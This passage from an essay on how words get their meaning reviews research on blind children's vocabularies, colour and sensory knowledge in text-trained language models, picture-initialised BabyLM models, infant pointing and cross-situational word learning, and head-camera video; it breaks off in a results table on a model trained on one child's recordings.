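Adults have had decades to make up for a missing sense, so the effect of blindness might be larger in small children. *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024) reports on 40 blind children aged 7 to 57 months. Parents went through a standard list and marked the words their child said. The researchers worked out the age at which a typical sighted child says that many words. A 30-month-old with the vocabulary of a typical 25-month-old, for example, counted as five months behind.

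The blind children were about seven months behind on average, but they ranged from 11 months ahead to more than 44 months behind. Their words were much like those of sighted children with vocabularies of the same size. The proportions of nouns, concrete words and words for things people mainly see did not differ significantly. The only difference was that blind children were more likely to say a visual word if they could experience the thing it named in some way other than sight.

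A more detailed study, *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025), matched each of 36 blind children with two sighted children who said the same number of words. The blind children were less likely to say highly visual words like "blue" and "see", but just as likely to say abstract words and words for sounds. Even so, some of them were saying words like "green" by the age of one and a half. Elika Bergelson, who worked on both studies, concludes in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *From the mouths of babes* that direct perceptual input isn't strictly required.

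That is true of perceiving the particular thing a word stands for, but a learner may still need other kinds of perception. Blind children hear, touch, smell and taste, and adults put objects into their hands and name them. They also have joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other does. It usually develops later in blind children, who can't follow a parent's gaze and who tend to gesture towards nearby things with an open palm instead of pointing. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson suggest that such differences may help explain the early delay, though the evidence linking them to word learning is thin.

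So Harnad can accept all of these results. A blind child can ground "bird" in birdsong and "feather" in the feel of feathers, then use those words to learn about crows. The results do count against the stricter view that people must have perceived whatever their words stand for. But nobody has studied a person with no senses at all, so the evidence from people doesn't cover a case like that of a text-only model.

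### What models can tell us about colours and touch

Early work on models concentrated on colour, because colours have a known structure that researchers can compare with embeddings. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues compared how text-trained models represent colour words with how far apart the colours are on a scale designed to match human perception. The two corresponded to a significant degree, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. A model trained on text could therefore place "orange" nearer to "red" than to "green", much as blind adults do.

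Since then, models have also become good at naming the colours of things. In a 2025 study by Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, described by Hauptman and colleagues, GPT-4 gave "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, a kind of salamander. Smaller models sometimes answered "green" for bananas, as one might expect if they had learned from people who mention a banana's colour mainly when it is unusual. Larger models evidently avoid this mistake, perhaps because their training text includes a children's book or an encyclopaedia that gives the usual colour.

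Hauptman and colleagues also put their questions about colourful objects to a version of GPT-4 that takes only text. Like Harnad, they treat it as a model trained only on text, although some of its information about colour may come from pictures. Its answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. The researchers then compared judgements of how much more colourful one object in a pair was than the other, such as the fairy-tale book and the manual. Here the model's correlation was 0.60 with blind people but only 0.23 with sighted people. We would expect this if the model and the blind participants had both learned about colour from language, but with only thirty pairs the gap between the correlations could be chance.

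The model's explanations are a poor guide to how it reached its answers. When it explained its estimate of the manual's colours, it included the words "Most I've seen". People write such things about manuals, so a model trained on text will produce them too.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison that covers the other senses and movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* compares people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings that models gave. The human ratings came from two surveys. In one, 829 people rated words on general qualities such as how pleasant or familiar the thing is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience each thing through six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body. For example, someone might give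 "quince" a high score for taste and a low one for the feet.

The models agreed best with people on the general qualities, less well on the senses, and least on movement. Models that had also learned from images agreed more closely with people on visual qualities. This supports the view that text leaves a gap, and that the gap is largest for what we do with our bodies.

But the survey asks people to report their own experience. Someone born blind who answered truthfully would also differ from most of the 3,500 on vision, and we wouldn't conclude that they didn't know what "cloud" meant. A model has no experience to report, so its rating can only be a prediction of what people will say. A low score shows that the prediction is poor, which might be because the model knows little about how people use their hands or because people rarely write about it.

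### Giving a model its words by pointing

These studies compare learners that have perception with learners that don't, but the two usually differ in many other ways. A cleaner experiment would take two copies of one learner and show things to only one of them. Bylinina (2026) did this with small language models in *Augustinian BabyLM*. BabyLM is a yearly competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child receives.

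Most models start with random numbers as the embedding of each word, and training gradually replaces them with something useful. Bylinina gave some words a better start:

1. She took four collections of photographs in which people had marked regions and labelled them with words, about 563,000 regions in all.
2. For each word, an image model turned every region with that label into a list of 768 numbers, and a program averaged the lists. The average for "banana" thus combined many pictures of bananas.
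3. These averages replaced the random numbers in the word's embedding. Words that never labelled a region kept their random start.
4. She then trained the model on text alone, about 10 million words of it, which it went through ten times.

Comparison models were trained on the same text in the same way but started with random embeddings for every word. The image models had learned from pictures without captions, so human language entered only through the labels, which are in effect a record of people pointing at things and naming them. Only about a tenth of the distinct words in the text labelled a region, but these common words make up 85 per cent of the running text.

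Bylinina used three image models and three vocabulary sizes, giving nine pairs of models to compare. On a test of whether a model prefers true statements about the properties of things, the models that started with pictures did better in all nine pairs, by an average of 1.30 points out of 100. The gain was 3.65 points in a harder version that introduces a made-up word for the thing, but it disappeared when the test added distracting material. Grammar scores rose in some pairs and fell in others, with an average change near zero. When she trained one pair three times from different random starts, the properties test was the only one of its type on which the gain appeared every time.

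The effect is small, but it appears where one would expect. Seeing bananas should improve knowledge of what bananas are like, but not of where verbs go in a sentence.

### Cucumbers, dunes and common words

Bylinina built a test of visual properties to examine the effect more closely. Each item has two sentences that differ in one noun, such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green", and the model is right if it gives the sensible one a higher probability. There are 7,416 items on colour, material, size and shape, and untrained models score about 50 per cent, which is chance. After training, the models that had started with pictures scored between two and three percentage points higher than the others, with the largest gain on colour. Neither kind of model did very well, and even the better one was right only 64 per cent of the time on colour.

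If the pictures explain the gain, it should be largest for the words that started with them. But when Bylinina adjusted the groups to have the same mix of common and rare words, pairs in which both nouns had started with pictures gained 1.2 points and the rest gained 1.0, which is practically the same. Before the adjustment, the gains were about three points and one point. The adjustment matters because people mostly label pictures with common words, and a model learns more about common words anyway. Among the most frequent words, there were 726 pairs in which both nouns had pictures and only 3 in which one did not.

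The models also split rare words into pieces, and three-quarters of the nouns that supposedly had no pictures contained a piece that did. So the test can show that starting with pictures helps the model as a whole, but not that it helps in particular with the words for the things pictured.

Bylinina tried to settle this by generating pictures for words that had none. A language model described scenes containing the objects these words name, an image generator drew the scenes, and another program located each object in the drawings. This supplied pictures for 1,155 more words, most of them uncommon. If pictures were what helped, results should have improved for these words and stayed the same for the others, but results for these words did not improve.

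The drawings seem to be the reason. Cosine similarity measures how alike two embeddings are, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.002 between two words with real photographs and was 0.71 between two words with generated pictures. Bylinina attributes the higher similarity to the generator's style, which all the drawings shared. The new words had nearly identical starting points, so the experiment couldn't show whether distinct examples would have helped.

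### What was left of the pictures

The pictures had a lasting effect even though the embeddings changed almost completely. By the end of training, the average cosine similarity between a word's embedding and its starting point had fallen from 1 to about 0.15. But the pattern of similarities among the words still partly matched the pattern among their pictures, with a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.10 in models that never had the pictures. (After correcting for what all the embeddings have in common, the correlations for these nouns fall to 0.09 and 0.02.) So the pictures' influence survived mostly as relations among words. For theories that explain meaning by conceptual role, this suggests that perception can shape a word's role without remaining attached to the word.

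More surprisingly, the effect extended to words that don't name anything people can point to. People label regions with phrases such as "the three dogs", so "the" and "three" also got averages of everything they had labelled. The models kept more of this pattern for such function words than for most nouns. They also became better at guessing function words that Bylinina had hidden in new text, by 0.080 on the logarithmic scale used in training, which is like raising the probability of the right word from 50 to 54 per cent. There was almost no change for words that had started without pictures. Scores on the standard tests did not reflect the improvement, apart from a rise on some questions about number that Bylinina regards as only suggestive.

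Bylinina concludes that ostension reaches further than we tend to think, but the results might have another explanation. Two words that often occur in the same labels get averages of many of the same image regions, so their embeddings start out similar. The labels would therefore pass on a fact about language, namely which words people use together, even if the pictures had no bearing on what the words mean. This explanation fits the finding that function words gained more than concrete nouns, for which the improvement was about 0.047 and was absent in one of three runs. Giving each word the pictures of another, equally common word would help separate the two explanations.

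### Knowing how a thing looks and referring to it

All these tests measure what a person or a model knows about things, not how well their words refer. The blind participants who said that hippos have fur were wrong about hippos, just as Luke, the logic student, was wrong about Peano. We can count the participants' answers as errors only because we assume that their word "hippo" refers to hippos.

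Hauptman and colleagues mention a study in which all the sighted participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears white, while only half the blind participants did. The other blind participants had presumably eaten bananas and could recognise one by its feel and smell. GPT-4 gets the colour of axolotls right, which many English speakers could not do. If knowing how things look were what makes words refer, GPT-4 would have a better claim to refer to axolotls than those speakers do, and a better claim to refer to bananas than a blind person who is holding one but doesn't know its colour.

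Knowing how a thing looks isn't enough either, as Ana's mistake about the pear in Tom's kitchen showed. But it does help people to pick things out, which Marconi called referential competence. Blind people usually have another way of doing this. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) found that blind people gestured less than sighted people when asked to act out animals and things too large to handle, but just as much for things they could pick up. A text-only model has no way of picking anything out. Bylinina's models started with the look of bananas, and this form of pointing slightly improved what they could say about them. But the models still couldn't recognise a banana, because they couldn't take in pictures.

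Colour words are the hardest case, because how yellow looks seems to be most of what there is to know about it. A person born blind doesn't know how yellow looks, so part of the word's meaning is arguably missing for them. But when they ask what colour a marigold is, they are asking about its colour. Even the blind man in Locke's example, who thinks that yellow is a texture, is mistaken only if his word "yellow" refers to the colour.

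## How children work out what a word names

Bylinina's models started out with pictures of bananas in which people had marked and labelled each banana. A toddler who hears "banana" in a kitchen has no such marks. She can see a table, a brother, a bowl and several kinds of fruit, and she has to work out which of them the word names. Pointing can partly replace the marks, but parents often talk without pointing, and it helps only a child who knows to look where the finger points.

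Psychologists can't ask one-year-olds what they think a word means, so they watch what infants look at or reach for after hearing it.

### The speaker's eyes or the infant's own

In 1991 the psychologist Dare Baldwin tested whether infants attach a new word to whatever they are looking at when they hear it, and found no tendency to do so. The study gave new names to unfamiliar toys in front of 64 infants aged 16 to 19 months. Sometimes the experimenter looked at and named the toy the infant was already looking at, and sometimes a different toy. Infants who attached the name to the toy they were looking at would have picked the wrong toy in the second case.

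Infants find it easier to avoid attaching a name to the wrong toy than to attach it to the right one. In Baldwin's 1993 study, only infants of 18 and 19 months could work out which toy the experimenter had named when they had been looking at a different one. Infants of 14 and 15 months didn't reliably learn a name even when the experimenter named the toy they were looking at.

*Grounding Word Learning in Space* describes another of Baldwin's experiments, in which the child couldn't see either toy when the experimenter named one. The experimenter showed the child two new toys several times, always one on the left of the table and the other on the right. Then, out of the child's view, the experimenter put each toy in its own bucket and placed the buckets on either side of the table. The experimenter looked into one bucket and said "Modi!", then took out the toy from the other bucket first and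 let the child examine it. Asked for the modi later, children usually chose the toy from the bucket the experimenter had looked into, not the first toy they saw after hearing the word.

Baldwin concluded that children work out what the speaker means to refer to. *Grounding Word Learning in Space* offers a simpler explanation. Each toy had its own side of the table, so a child could link "modi" with the side the experimenter was facing, and that side with a toy. On this account, the child only has to follow the speaker's gaze to a place, not work out what the speaker means.

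A third experiment, by Baldwin and colleagues, is harder to explain this way. According to *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition*, children heard a new word while looking at a new toy. They learned the word when the speaker was in view and looking at the toy too, but not when the speaker was out of sight and seemed to be on the phone, even though they heard the word and saw the toy together in both cases.

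### Pointing and grasping

Pointing might help infants work out what a word names only because it draws their eyes to one spot. If so, any movement towards an object should work as well. *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds* (Pomiechowska and Csibra, 2022) compared pointing with grasping. In both, an arm moves towards an object, but people point to show something to somebody, and they usually grasp a thing because they want it.

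Researchers showed videos to Hungarian 12-month-olds, 16 in each of four experiments, and recorded where the infants looked. Two unfamiliar objects stood on a table. A hand pointed to one of them, and a voice said the Hungarian for "A mize. Wow, a mize! A mize." The voice then asked either where the mize was or where something with a different new name was. The researchers scored the infants' looks from −1 (only at the other object) to +1 (only at the object the hand had pointed to).

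| What the infants saw and heard | Score on hearing the taught name | Score on hearing a different new name |
|---|---|---|
| Hand points, then voice names | 0.34 | −0.29 |
| Hand grasps, then voice names | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Voice names, then hand grasps | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| Hand points, voice names, objects swap places behind a curtain | 0.06 | −0.18 |

Infants who saw a hand point to an object looked towards it when they heard its name, and towards the other object when they heard a different name. Infants who saw the hand grasp an object favoured that object whichever name they heard. They had looked at it for as long as the other infants looked at the one pointed to, so attention alone didn't teach them the word. But when the speech came first, grasping worked much like pointing. Pomiechowska and Csibra think the infants could tell from the lively speech that somebody was addressing them,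 so they took the movement that followed as part of the message.

The groups were small. In the first experiment the infants' looks differed only during the first second, the one shown in the table, and in the table's last row the score for the taught name is too close to zero to rule out chance. Pomiechowska and Csibra also accept that grasping might have taught the word with more repetition. The test came seconds after the lesson, which may be why these 12-month-olds succeeded where Baldwin's 14-month-olds had not.

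### An object or a place?

Tauzin, Srdoc and Mueller (2025), in *What or where?*, tested whether infants take a pointing finger to indicate an object or a place. In Vienna, an experimenter greeted each 14-month-old by name, put a toy seal and a toy sloth on the table, and pointed to one of them, say, the seal. Then she swapped the toys while the infant watched and said "Now it's your turn!" Infants who thought she had pointed to the seal should choose it in its new position, while those who thought she had pointed to a place should choose the sloth, which was now there.

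Of the 24 infants, 18 showed a preference, and 15 of those preferred the toy that was now in the place she had pointed to. This could have been a habit of reaching where the arm had been, so in a second experiment the researchers took away the signs that she was talking to the infant. She wore dark sunglasses, spoke as she would to an adult and didn't use the infant's name. A mere habit should have persisted, but the preference disappeared. In a third experiment she also named the toy, saying "This is a Garme", and 17 of the 21 infants with a preference still favoured the place.

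This seems to conflict with the last row of the Hungarian results, where infants who heard a second new name looked for the object that had not been pointed to, even though it had moved. But the infants in Vienna were not asked for the Garme. They were told "It's your turn", which invites a choice of any toy, so an infant could have learned which toy was the Garme and still reached for the other. It may also matter that 80 of the 169 infants whom Tauzin and colleagues tested never passed the warm-up, which required them to choose, twice in a row, the toy the experimenter pointed to.

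Tauzin and colleagues suggest that infants take a pointing finger to indicate the most relevant thing in that direction. They don't think the infants took it to refer to the left side of the table. In ordinary life, this would teach infants the right word, because objects rarely swap places while someone is naming them. It also means that pointing shows infants only where to look, and they need something else to work out what to look for.

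### How much an infant must understand

*A New Look at Infant Pointing* (Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski, 2007) proposes that infants who point at 12 months are already trying, in some sense, to influence what an adult has in mind. If so, they probably also bring a good deal of understanding to other people's pointing. A set of lecture notes, *From Joint Action to Communication*, defends a view that credits infants with less understanding. A person can grasp a cup with a hand, a mouth or a foot, and an infant can recognise all of these as grasping without thinking about anyone's mind. Perhaps infants likewise treat pointing to an object and saying its name as two ways of performing the same action, without any idea of what the speaker intends.

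Both views fit the grasping experiment, because on both, pointing belongs with naming and grasping doesn't. The lean view suits Wittgenstein fairly well, since recognising a kind of action is the sort of preparation he thought a learner needs. Brinck (2006), in *The origin and essence of linguistic reference*, argues that getting from pointing to words takes a further step, because pointing singles out something in a shared space only while both people attend to it, whereas a word keeps its meaning afterwards. Luchkina and Waxman (2021) conclude that at around their first birthday infants begin to link words to things through a mental representation, which lets them understand talk about absent things, and that they do so more robustly by their second.

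Eye contact may help at an earlier stage. Dolan (2026), in *Eye contact may act as a learning "switch" for babies' brains*, describes a study of infants in Britain and Singapore which suggests that it helps them decide which words are worth learning. It may do this by synchronizing an infant's brain activity with the speaker's. There is also a good deal of evidence that infants who are better at joint attention have larger vocabularies. But *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a systematic review, notes that these studies are mostly correlational, so they can't show that one causes the other. Infants who already know more words might be easier to share attention with.

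### Comparing one occasion with another

A learner with no help from anybody's eyes or hands can still compare occasions. This is cross-situational learning, and it can start with very little. Suppose a learner hears two new words, "dax" and "zib", with a whisk and a sieve on the table. Either word could go with either thing. Next day the learner hears "dax" and "lat", and sees a whisk and a ladle. Here is how often each word and each thing have turned up together:

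| | sieve | whisk | ladle |
|---|---|---|---|
| dax | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| zib | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lat | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"Dax" goes with the whisk, which was there both times. "Zib" could still name the sieve or the whisk, and "lat" the whisk or the ladle. Counting how often each word occurs with each object won't settle which, as *Reinforcement and inference in cross-situational word learning* explains for a similar case. But a learner who assumes that each thing has only one name can rule out the whisk, because it is already a dax, and conclude that the zib is the sieve and the lat is the ladle.

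Yu and Smith (2007), in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*, tested whether 38 students could learn what words named by comparing the trials in which they heard them. They paired invented words with pictures of uncommon objects, such as a rasp and a facial sauna. On each trial the students saw several pictures and heard the same number of words, with nothing to show which went with which. Each word came up six times, always with its picture on the screen, and training took less than six minutes. The students then heard each word and chose among four pictures.

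| Words and pictures per trial | Possible pairings per trial | Trials | Words learned, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 54 | more than 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 36 | more than 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 27 | almost 10 |

Guessing would have given four or five correct answers. Before the test, many students told the researchers they were sure they knew none of the words.

In a second experiment, Yu and Smith kept four words and pictures on each trial and changed the size of the vocabulary. Students who had to learn 9 words got between 5 and 6 of them, even with twelve repetitions, while those who had to learn 18 got between 9 and 10 with only six. In a larger vocabulary, any wrong pair appears together less often. Roads and Love's matching of word and picture embeddings also got easier as the vocabulary grew. Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*,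 found that infants of 12 and 14 months can also learn word-picture pairs across trials.

Cross-situational learning still depends on perception, even though it involves no pointing. The students could learn each word only because they had seen the picture that went with it. These results are therefore consistent with Harnad's view that some words must be tied to the senses, since he doesn't require that pointing make the connection.

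### One guess at a time

Yu and Smith tested their students only at the end, so they couldn't see how the students had reached their answers. Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013), in *Propose but verify*, argue that a learner makes one guess at a word's meaning and forgets the alternatives, rather than keeping a tally. On their account, the learner keeps the guess if it fits the next time the word comes up, and otherwise makes a new one.

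To test this, they asked 15 students to click on a picture each time they heard a word. Each of 12 words came up five times, with five pictures on the screen. If "zud" meant a bear, there was a bear every time. Suppose a student clicked on a door the first time. A student who had been keeping a tally should have some memory that a bear was there too, and should do better than chance on the next "zud". But students who had just guessed wrong were right one time in five, no better than chance, and their eyes didn't linger on the bear. Further experiments in which some screens showed only two pictures gave the same result.

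A learner like this can still succeed, because only the right guess keeps being confirmed. With five pictures, the chance of having guessed the right one by the fifth occasion is 1 − (4/5)⁵, or about 67 per cent, if the learner never forgets a right guess and no wrong guess is confirmed by luck. The students did much worse, partly because they sometimes forgot a right guess.

The case for single guesses is stronger in scenes from real life, where there may be hundreds of things to tally. In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) showed 37 adults 40-second videos of parents talking to infants of 12 to 15 months. The videos were silent except for a beep when the parent said a particular word, which the adults had to guess. All the words were among the most common that parents use. At least half the viewers guessed right in only 7 per cent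 of the videos, and fewer than a third did in 90 per cent. Twelve children aged three to five, who watched a shorter version, found the same videos easy or hard as the adults did.

Then the researchers replaced the beep with an invented word, such as "mipen", and showed new viewers five videos for each word. Some people saw one clear video and four unclear ones, in different orders. Those who saw the clear video first did best, and 37 per cent of their final answers were right. Seeing it third or fifth helped much less. If viewers had been adding up evidence, the order shouldn't have affected their final answers. Viewers who saw only unclear videos didn't improve at all.

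Someone watching a muted video may miss what the child in it finds interesting. Still, the viewers were picking up something about how the parent's and child's attention fitted together. They became less accurate when Trueswell et al. (2016) moved the signal by only one or two seconds from the moment the parent had spoken. This suggests that the best evidence comes in brief moments. Gleitman and Trueswell (2018), in *Easy Words*, go further and argue that storing every occasion on which a word is heard would make learning harder.

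Later experiments have weakened the claim that people forget everything but their guess. *What have we learned from 15 years of research* (Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which adults failed to learn some words, then met them again among new ones. They learned the old words better than the new ones, so they must have kept something from the first attempt. In another experiment, people who clicked on the right picture still glanced at wrong ones that had often appeared with the word. Roembke and colleagues favour a mixed account, in which associations build up slowly while explicit guesses direct attention.

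For young children, the evidence leans more towards single guesses. In *Four‐ and six‐year‐old children track a single meaning*, Wang, Luo and Li found that children of those ages do this when it is clear what the word refers to. If so, one early moment in which somebody makes the referent obvious could teach a child as much as many in which nobody does, and pointing is a good way to do that.

### Expectations about names

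All these experiments simplify the problem by showing separate pictures of separate things. A rabbit and its ears are nearly always present together, so counting how often each is present when a word is said would not show which one the word names. Yu and Smith accept that learners must start with some limits on what a word could mean. Psychologists have proposed three expectations that would narrow the choice, and these partly answer the problem Quine raised with "gavagai".

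The whole-object bias is the expectation that a name refers to a whole thing rather than one of its parts. It seems to appear early. *Can you see what I am talking about?* cites an experiment in which children of 12 and 19 months attached words to complex objects and not to their most striking parts. The shape bias is the expectation that a name covers things of the same shape, whatever their size or colour. It helps with "cup" and "spoon" but not with "milk", since milk has no shape of its own, and it would have encouraged Ana to call the pear in Tom's kitchen a quince. Mutual exclusivity is the expectation that a thing has only one name. It settled which things "zib" and "lat" named, and the Hungarian infants seemed to rely on it when they heard a different new name and looked at the object nobody had named.

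In the classic view, children need inborn constraints like these because every occasion on which they hear a word is so ambiguous. *Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning* contrasts this with statistical accounts, in which children accumulate evidence across occasions and don't have to settle a word's meaning on any one of them. The two views differ less than they seem to, because children need candidate meanings to gather evidence about, and a child who treats whole objects as the candidates is already using the whole-object bias.

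There is fairly good evidence that children learn the shape bias. In a small study published in 2002, Linda Smith and colleagues spent several weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for four kinds of object, each defined by its shape. These children began to extend new names by shape sooner than others their age, and they learned more object names outside the laboratory. Mutual exclusivity may depend on experience too. Krista Byers-Heinlein and Janet Werker found in 2009 that it was clear in infants learning one language, weaker in those learning two, and absent in those learning three. This makes sense, because most things have more than one name for a bilingual child.

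The whole-object bias looks like the best candidate for an inborn bias, although its appearance at 12 months doesn't prove that it is inborn, because by then infants have spent a year watching things move and be picked up in one piece. It may be a general expectation about objects that children apply to words, rather than something specific to language.

### Words nobody taught

Children learn words from other people's conversations, so they don't need somebody to name things for them. *Analyzing the effect of sibling number on input and output* summarizes the experiments. At two and a half, children can learn new nouns and verbs by overhearing them. At around two, they can learn nouns this way, even while doing something else. One experiment found that children learned from overheard speech at 16 months.

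These experiments don't entirely remove pointing, because the child can still watch one speaker point something out to another. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* argues that in most of them the children had to learn a single word, which the speakers repeated, stressed and put in sentences made for naming, often while looking or pointing at the object. *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants' Object Encoding* describes an experiment in which 18-month-olds learned an overheard name only when the two speakers were attending to the object together, which suggests that the looking and pointing matter. Augustine claimed to have learned words this way, by watching his elders name things to one another.

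Better evidence comes from places where adults don't talk much to infants. For *Early language experience in a Tseltal Mayan village*, Casillas et al. (2020) made daylong recordings of young children in southern Mexico. Adults and older children rarely spoke directly to them, and did so no more often as the children grew. Yet the children babbled, said their first words and combined words roughly on schedule. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech* (2020) reports that their first words came at the same age as those of Western children.

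That is strong evidence that children don't need a steady supply of naming lessons, but it doesn't show that they can do without any. In their busiest spells of interaction, the Tseltal children heard directed speech at nearly four times the usual rate, and if children learn most from a few clear moments, a few busy mornings could teach them a lot. First words are also a coarse measure. Cristia et al. (2019) cite considerable evidence that how much adults say to children affects how many words the children know and how fast they recognise them. According to *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, no one has found that the amount of speech children could overhear at home predicts their later vocabulary.

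Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020), in *Early language experience in a Papuan community*, point out that how much people talk to infants depends on the organisation of everyday life as well as on ideas about child-rearing. This makes it difficult to compare farming villages with cities, and a count of speech doesn't measure how often anybody pointed. A Tseltal child on her mother's back may see what her mother's hands are doing while her mother names it to somebody else.

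### Words that a finger can't pick out

In the muted videos, the only scenes that were clear to viewers were for common nouns naming whole objects, such as "bag", "ball" or "horse". None was for a verb, although half of the words were verbs. When a dog chases a cat, the cat is also fleeing the dog, so pointing at the scene doesn't show whether a verb means "chase" or "flee". In the laboratory, people can learn verbs by comparing situations, as *Seeking Meaning* notes, but in real scenes it is often hard to tell which of many events the speaker means.

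Sentences give better clues about a word's meaning. The blind child whom Landau and Gleitman studied could learn about "see" and "give" from the different sentences in which her mother used them. Letitia Naigles tested this in 1990 by showing sighted two-year-olds a duck pushing a rabbit into a squat while both animals waved an arm in circles. Some children heard "The duck is gorping the bunny" and others heard "The duck and the bunny are gorping". When the two actions then appeared on separate screens, children who had heard the first sentence looked longer at the pushing, and the others looked longer at the waving.

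In a 2009 study by Sylvia Yuan and Cynthia Fisher, two-year-olds watched two women talking, with nothing in view that could count as blicking. Children who heard sentences like "Jane blicked the baby!" later looked longer at a video of one person doing something to another than at a video of somebody acting alone. Children who had heard only "Jane blicked!" did not show this preference. The first group had learned how many people the verb involves before seeing what it stood for, but they would still have needed a scene, or many more sentences, to tell blicking from tickling.

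Parents also talk about things that aren't there or that nobody could point to. Medina and colleagues give the examples "Let's go to the zoo" and "Be nice to your little brother". If a parent points at a child who is being nice by sharing a biscuit, the pointing doesn't show whether the parent means being nice or sharing.

Ostension can plausibly explain how children learn the names of people and pets, and nouns for whole things that they can see and handle. These words make up a large part of a one-year-old's vocabulary. Sixteen of the 24 most common nouns in the parents' speech were of this kind, but even for these, only about one scene in six was clear to viewers. Children can also learn such words without pointing, through shared attention or by comparing the occasions when they hear a word.

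Learning other words depends on these nouns. Trueswell and colleagues observe that every theory of vocabulary growth begins with a stage when a child has little to go on except what is in view, since a child who knows no words can't get clues from sentences. The children in Naigles's experiment could use "The duck is gorping the bunny" only because they already knew "duck" and "bunny", the kind of words an adult can teach by pointing.

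## What models learn from video recorded by children's head cameras

The students who learned invented words by comparing trials always had a word's picture on the screen when they heard it. But children also hear words for things they can't see, as when a parent talks about the bus they missed or asks whether anyone has seen the other shoe. Psychologists have put small cameras on children's heads to find out how often the words a child hears match what the child can see.

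The best-known collection, SAYCam, comes from three children, called S, A and Y, whose families filmed for about two hours a week from the age of six months to about two and a half years. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025), SAYCam's researchers encouraged families to film one of those hours at a fixed time and the other at a random time. This should have kept parents from filming only the moments they thought worth recording. A newer collection, BabyView, covers 31 children and has clearer sound and a taller picture.

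### One utterance in eight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, measured the match in 325 hours of speech from the BabyView recordings of 19 children, aged 5 to 36 months. They used CLIP, the model that OpenAI trained on photographs and their captions:

1. Software transcribed the speech and divided it into utterances.
2. CLIP turned each utterance into an embedding, and did the same for one video frame per second while the utterance lasted.
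3. A program computed the cosine similarity between the utterance and each of its frames, and kept the highest value as the score.
4. The researchers counted an utterance as closely matched if it scored at least 0.24.

To check the scores against human judgement, they showed 732 pairs of frames and utterances to 80 people. Some saw an utterance and had to pick its frame out of four, and others saw a frame and had to pick its utterance. At the lowest scores, participants did little better than guessing. Their accuracy rose with the score and reached 50% at a score of about 0.25, close to the threshold.

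On average, 12.6 per cent of utterances were closely matched, though the figure was nearer 16 per cent in some families and nearer 8 in others. High-scoring utterances included "There's your green chair" and "Cornflakes". Low-scoring ones included "when we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows" and adults' conversations with each other.

The score is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. "Should I get you a fork?" scored fairly high in a kitchen with no fork in view. Adults reading aloud with the page in view also produced several high scores, perhaps because CLIP matched the speech to print that a baby can't read. Short utterances such as "Your bottle" tended to score low, though adults use phrases like this to name things. The method also misses a ball that rolls into view a second after somebody mentions it, and CLIP processes only the middle of each frame. So 12.6 per cent is a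 rough figure, and it comes only from English-speaking homes in the United States.

In *GAVAGAI*, Pal, Banerjee and Pani (2026) counted differently and got a similar result, estimating that 74 per cent of the content words in S's recordings name nothing in view.

Even when the object a word refers to is in view, other objects usually are too. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) examined head-camera images from 87 infant mealtimes for eight kinds of object, such as cups, spoons and tables. A single image typically showed several of them. But across meals the infants saw the same few individual objects again and again, which ought to make it easier to learn what the household's own cup is called.

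### Pulling frames and utterances together

In a paper in the journal *Science*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested whether association alone could link words to things in such conditions. They trained a model on 61 hours of S's video, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. It contained about 37,500 transcribed utterances and 600,000 frames, and covered roughly 1 per cent of S's waking hours. The model had no built-in expectations about words, such as the whole-object bias. It learned like this:

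1. A vision network, which had already trained on the child's video without any words, turns a frame into an embedding of 512 numbers.
2. Each word has an embedding of the same length. The model averages the embeddings of the words in an utterance.
3. The training program takes a few frames, each with an utterance from about the same moment, and computes the similarity between every frame and every utterance.
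4. It adjusts the word embeddings, and the last step of the vision network, so that each frame becomes more similar to its own utterance and less similar to the others.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the formula. For frame *i*, the model assigns utterance *j* the probability

exp(s(i, j)/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(s(i, k)/τ) over all the utterances *k*

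where s is the similarity and τ is a constant, 0.07, that magnifies small differences. Training raises this probability for the utterance that really went with the frame, and does the same in the other direction, from utterances to frames. Suppose a frame shows a ball, and its similarity is 0.3 to "here's your ball", 0.2 to "are you hungry?" and 0.1 to "off we go". The formula gives probabilities of 77.1, 18.5 and 4.4 per cent. If "here's your ball" was the right one, training pushes the 77.1 up and the others down.

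Many of the pairs are mismatched, since a parent may say "ball" while the camera faces a wall. But frames paired with "ball" still show balls more often than chance would predict, so the adjustments tend to pull the word's embedding toward images of balls. "Here's" occurs with all sorts of frames, so its embedding is pulled in all directions. This process is a form of cross-situational learning that doesn't explicitly count how often each word and object occur together.

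Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four images, and counted its answer as correct if it scored the right image as most similar to the word. One test used frames from S's videos, showing 22 common things and places such as "ball", "crib" and "kitchen". The other used pictures of 64 kinds of object on white backgrounds.

| Model | 22 categories from S's video | 64 kinds of new object |
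|---|---|---|
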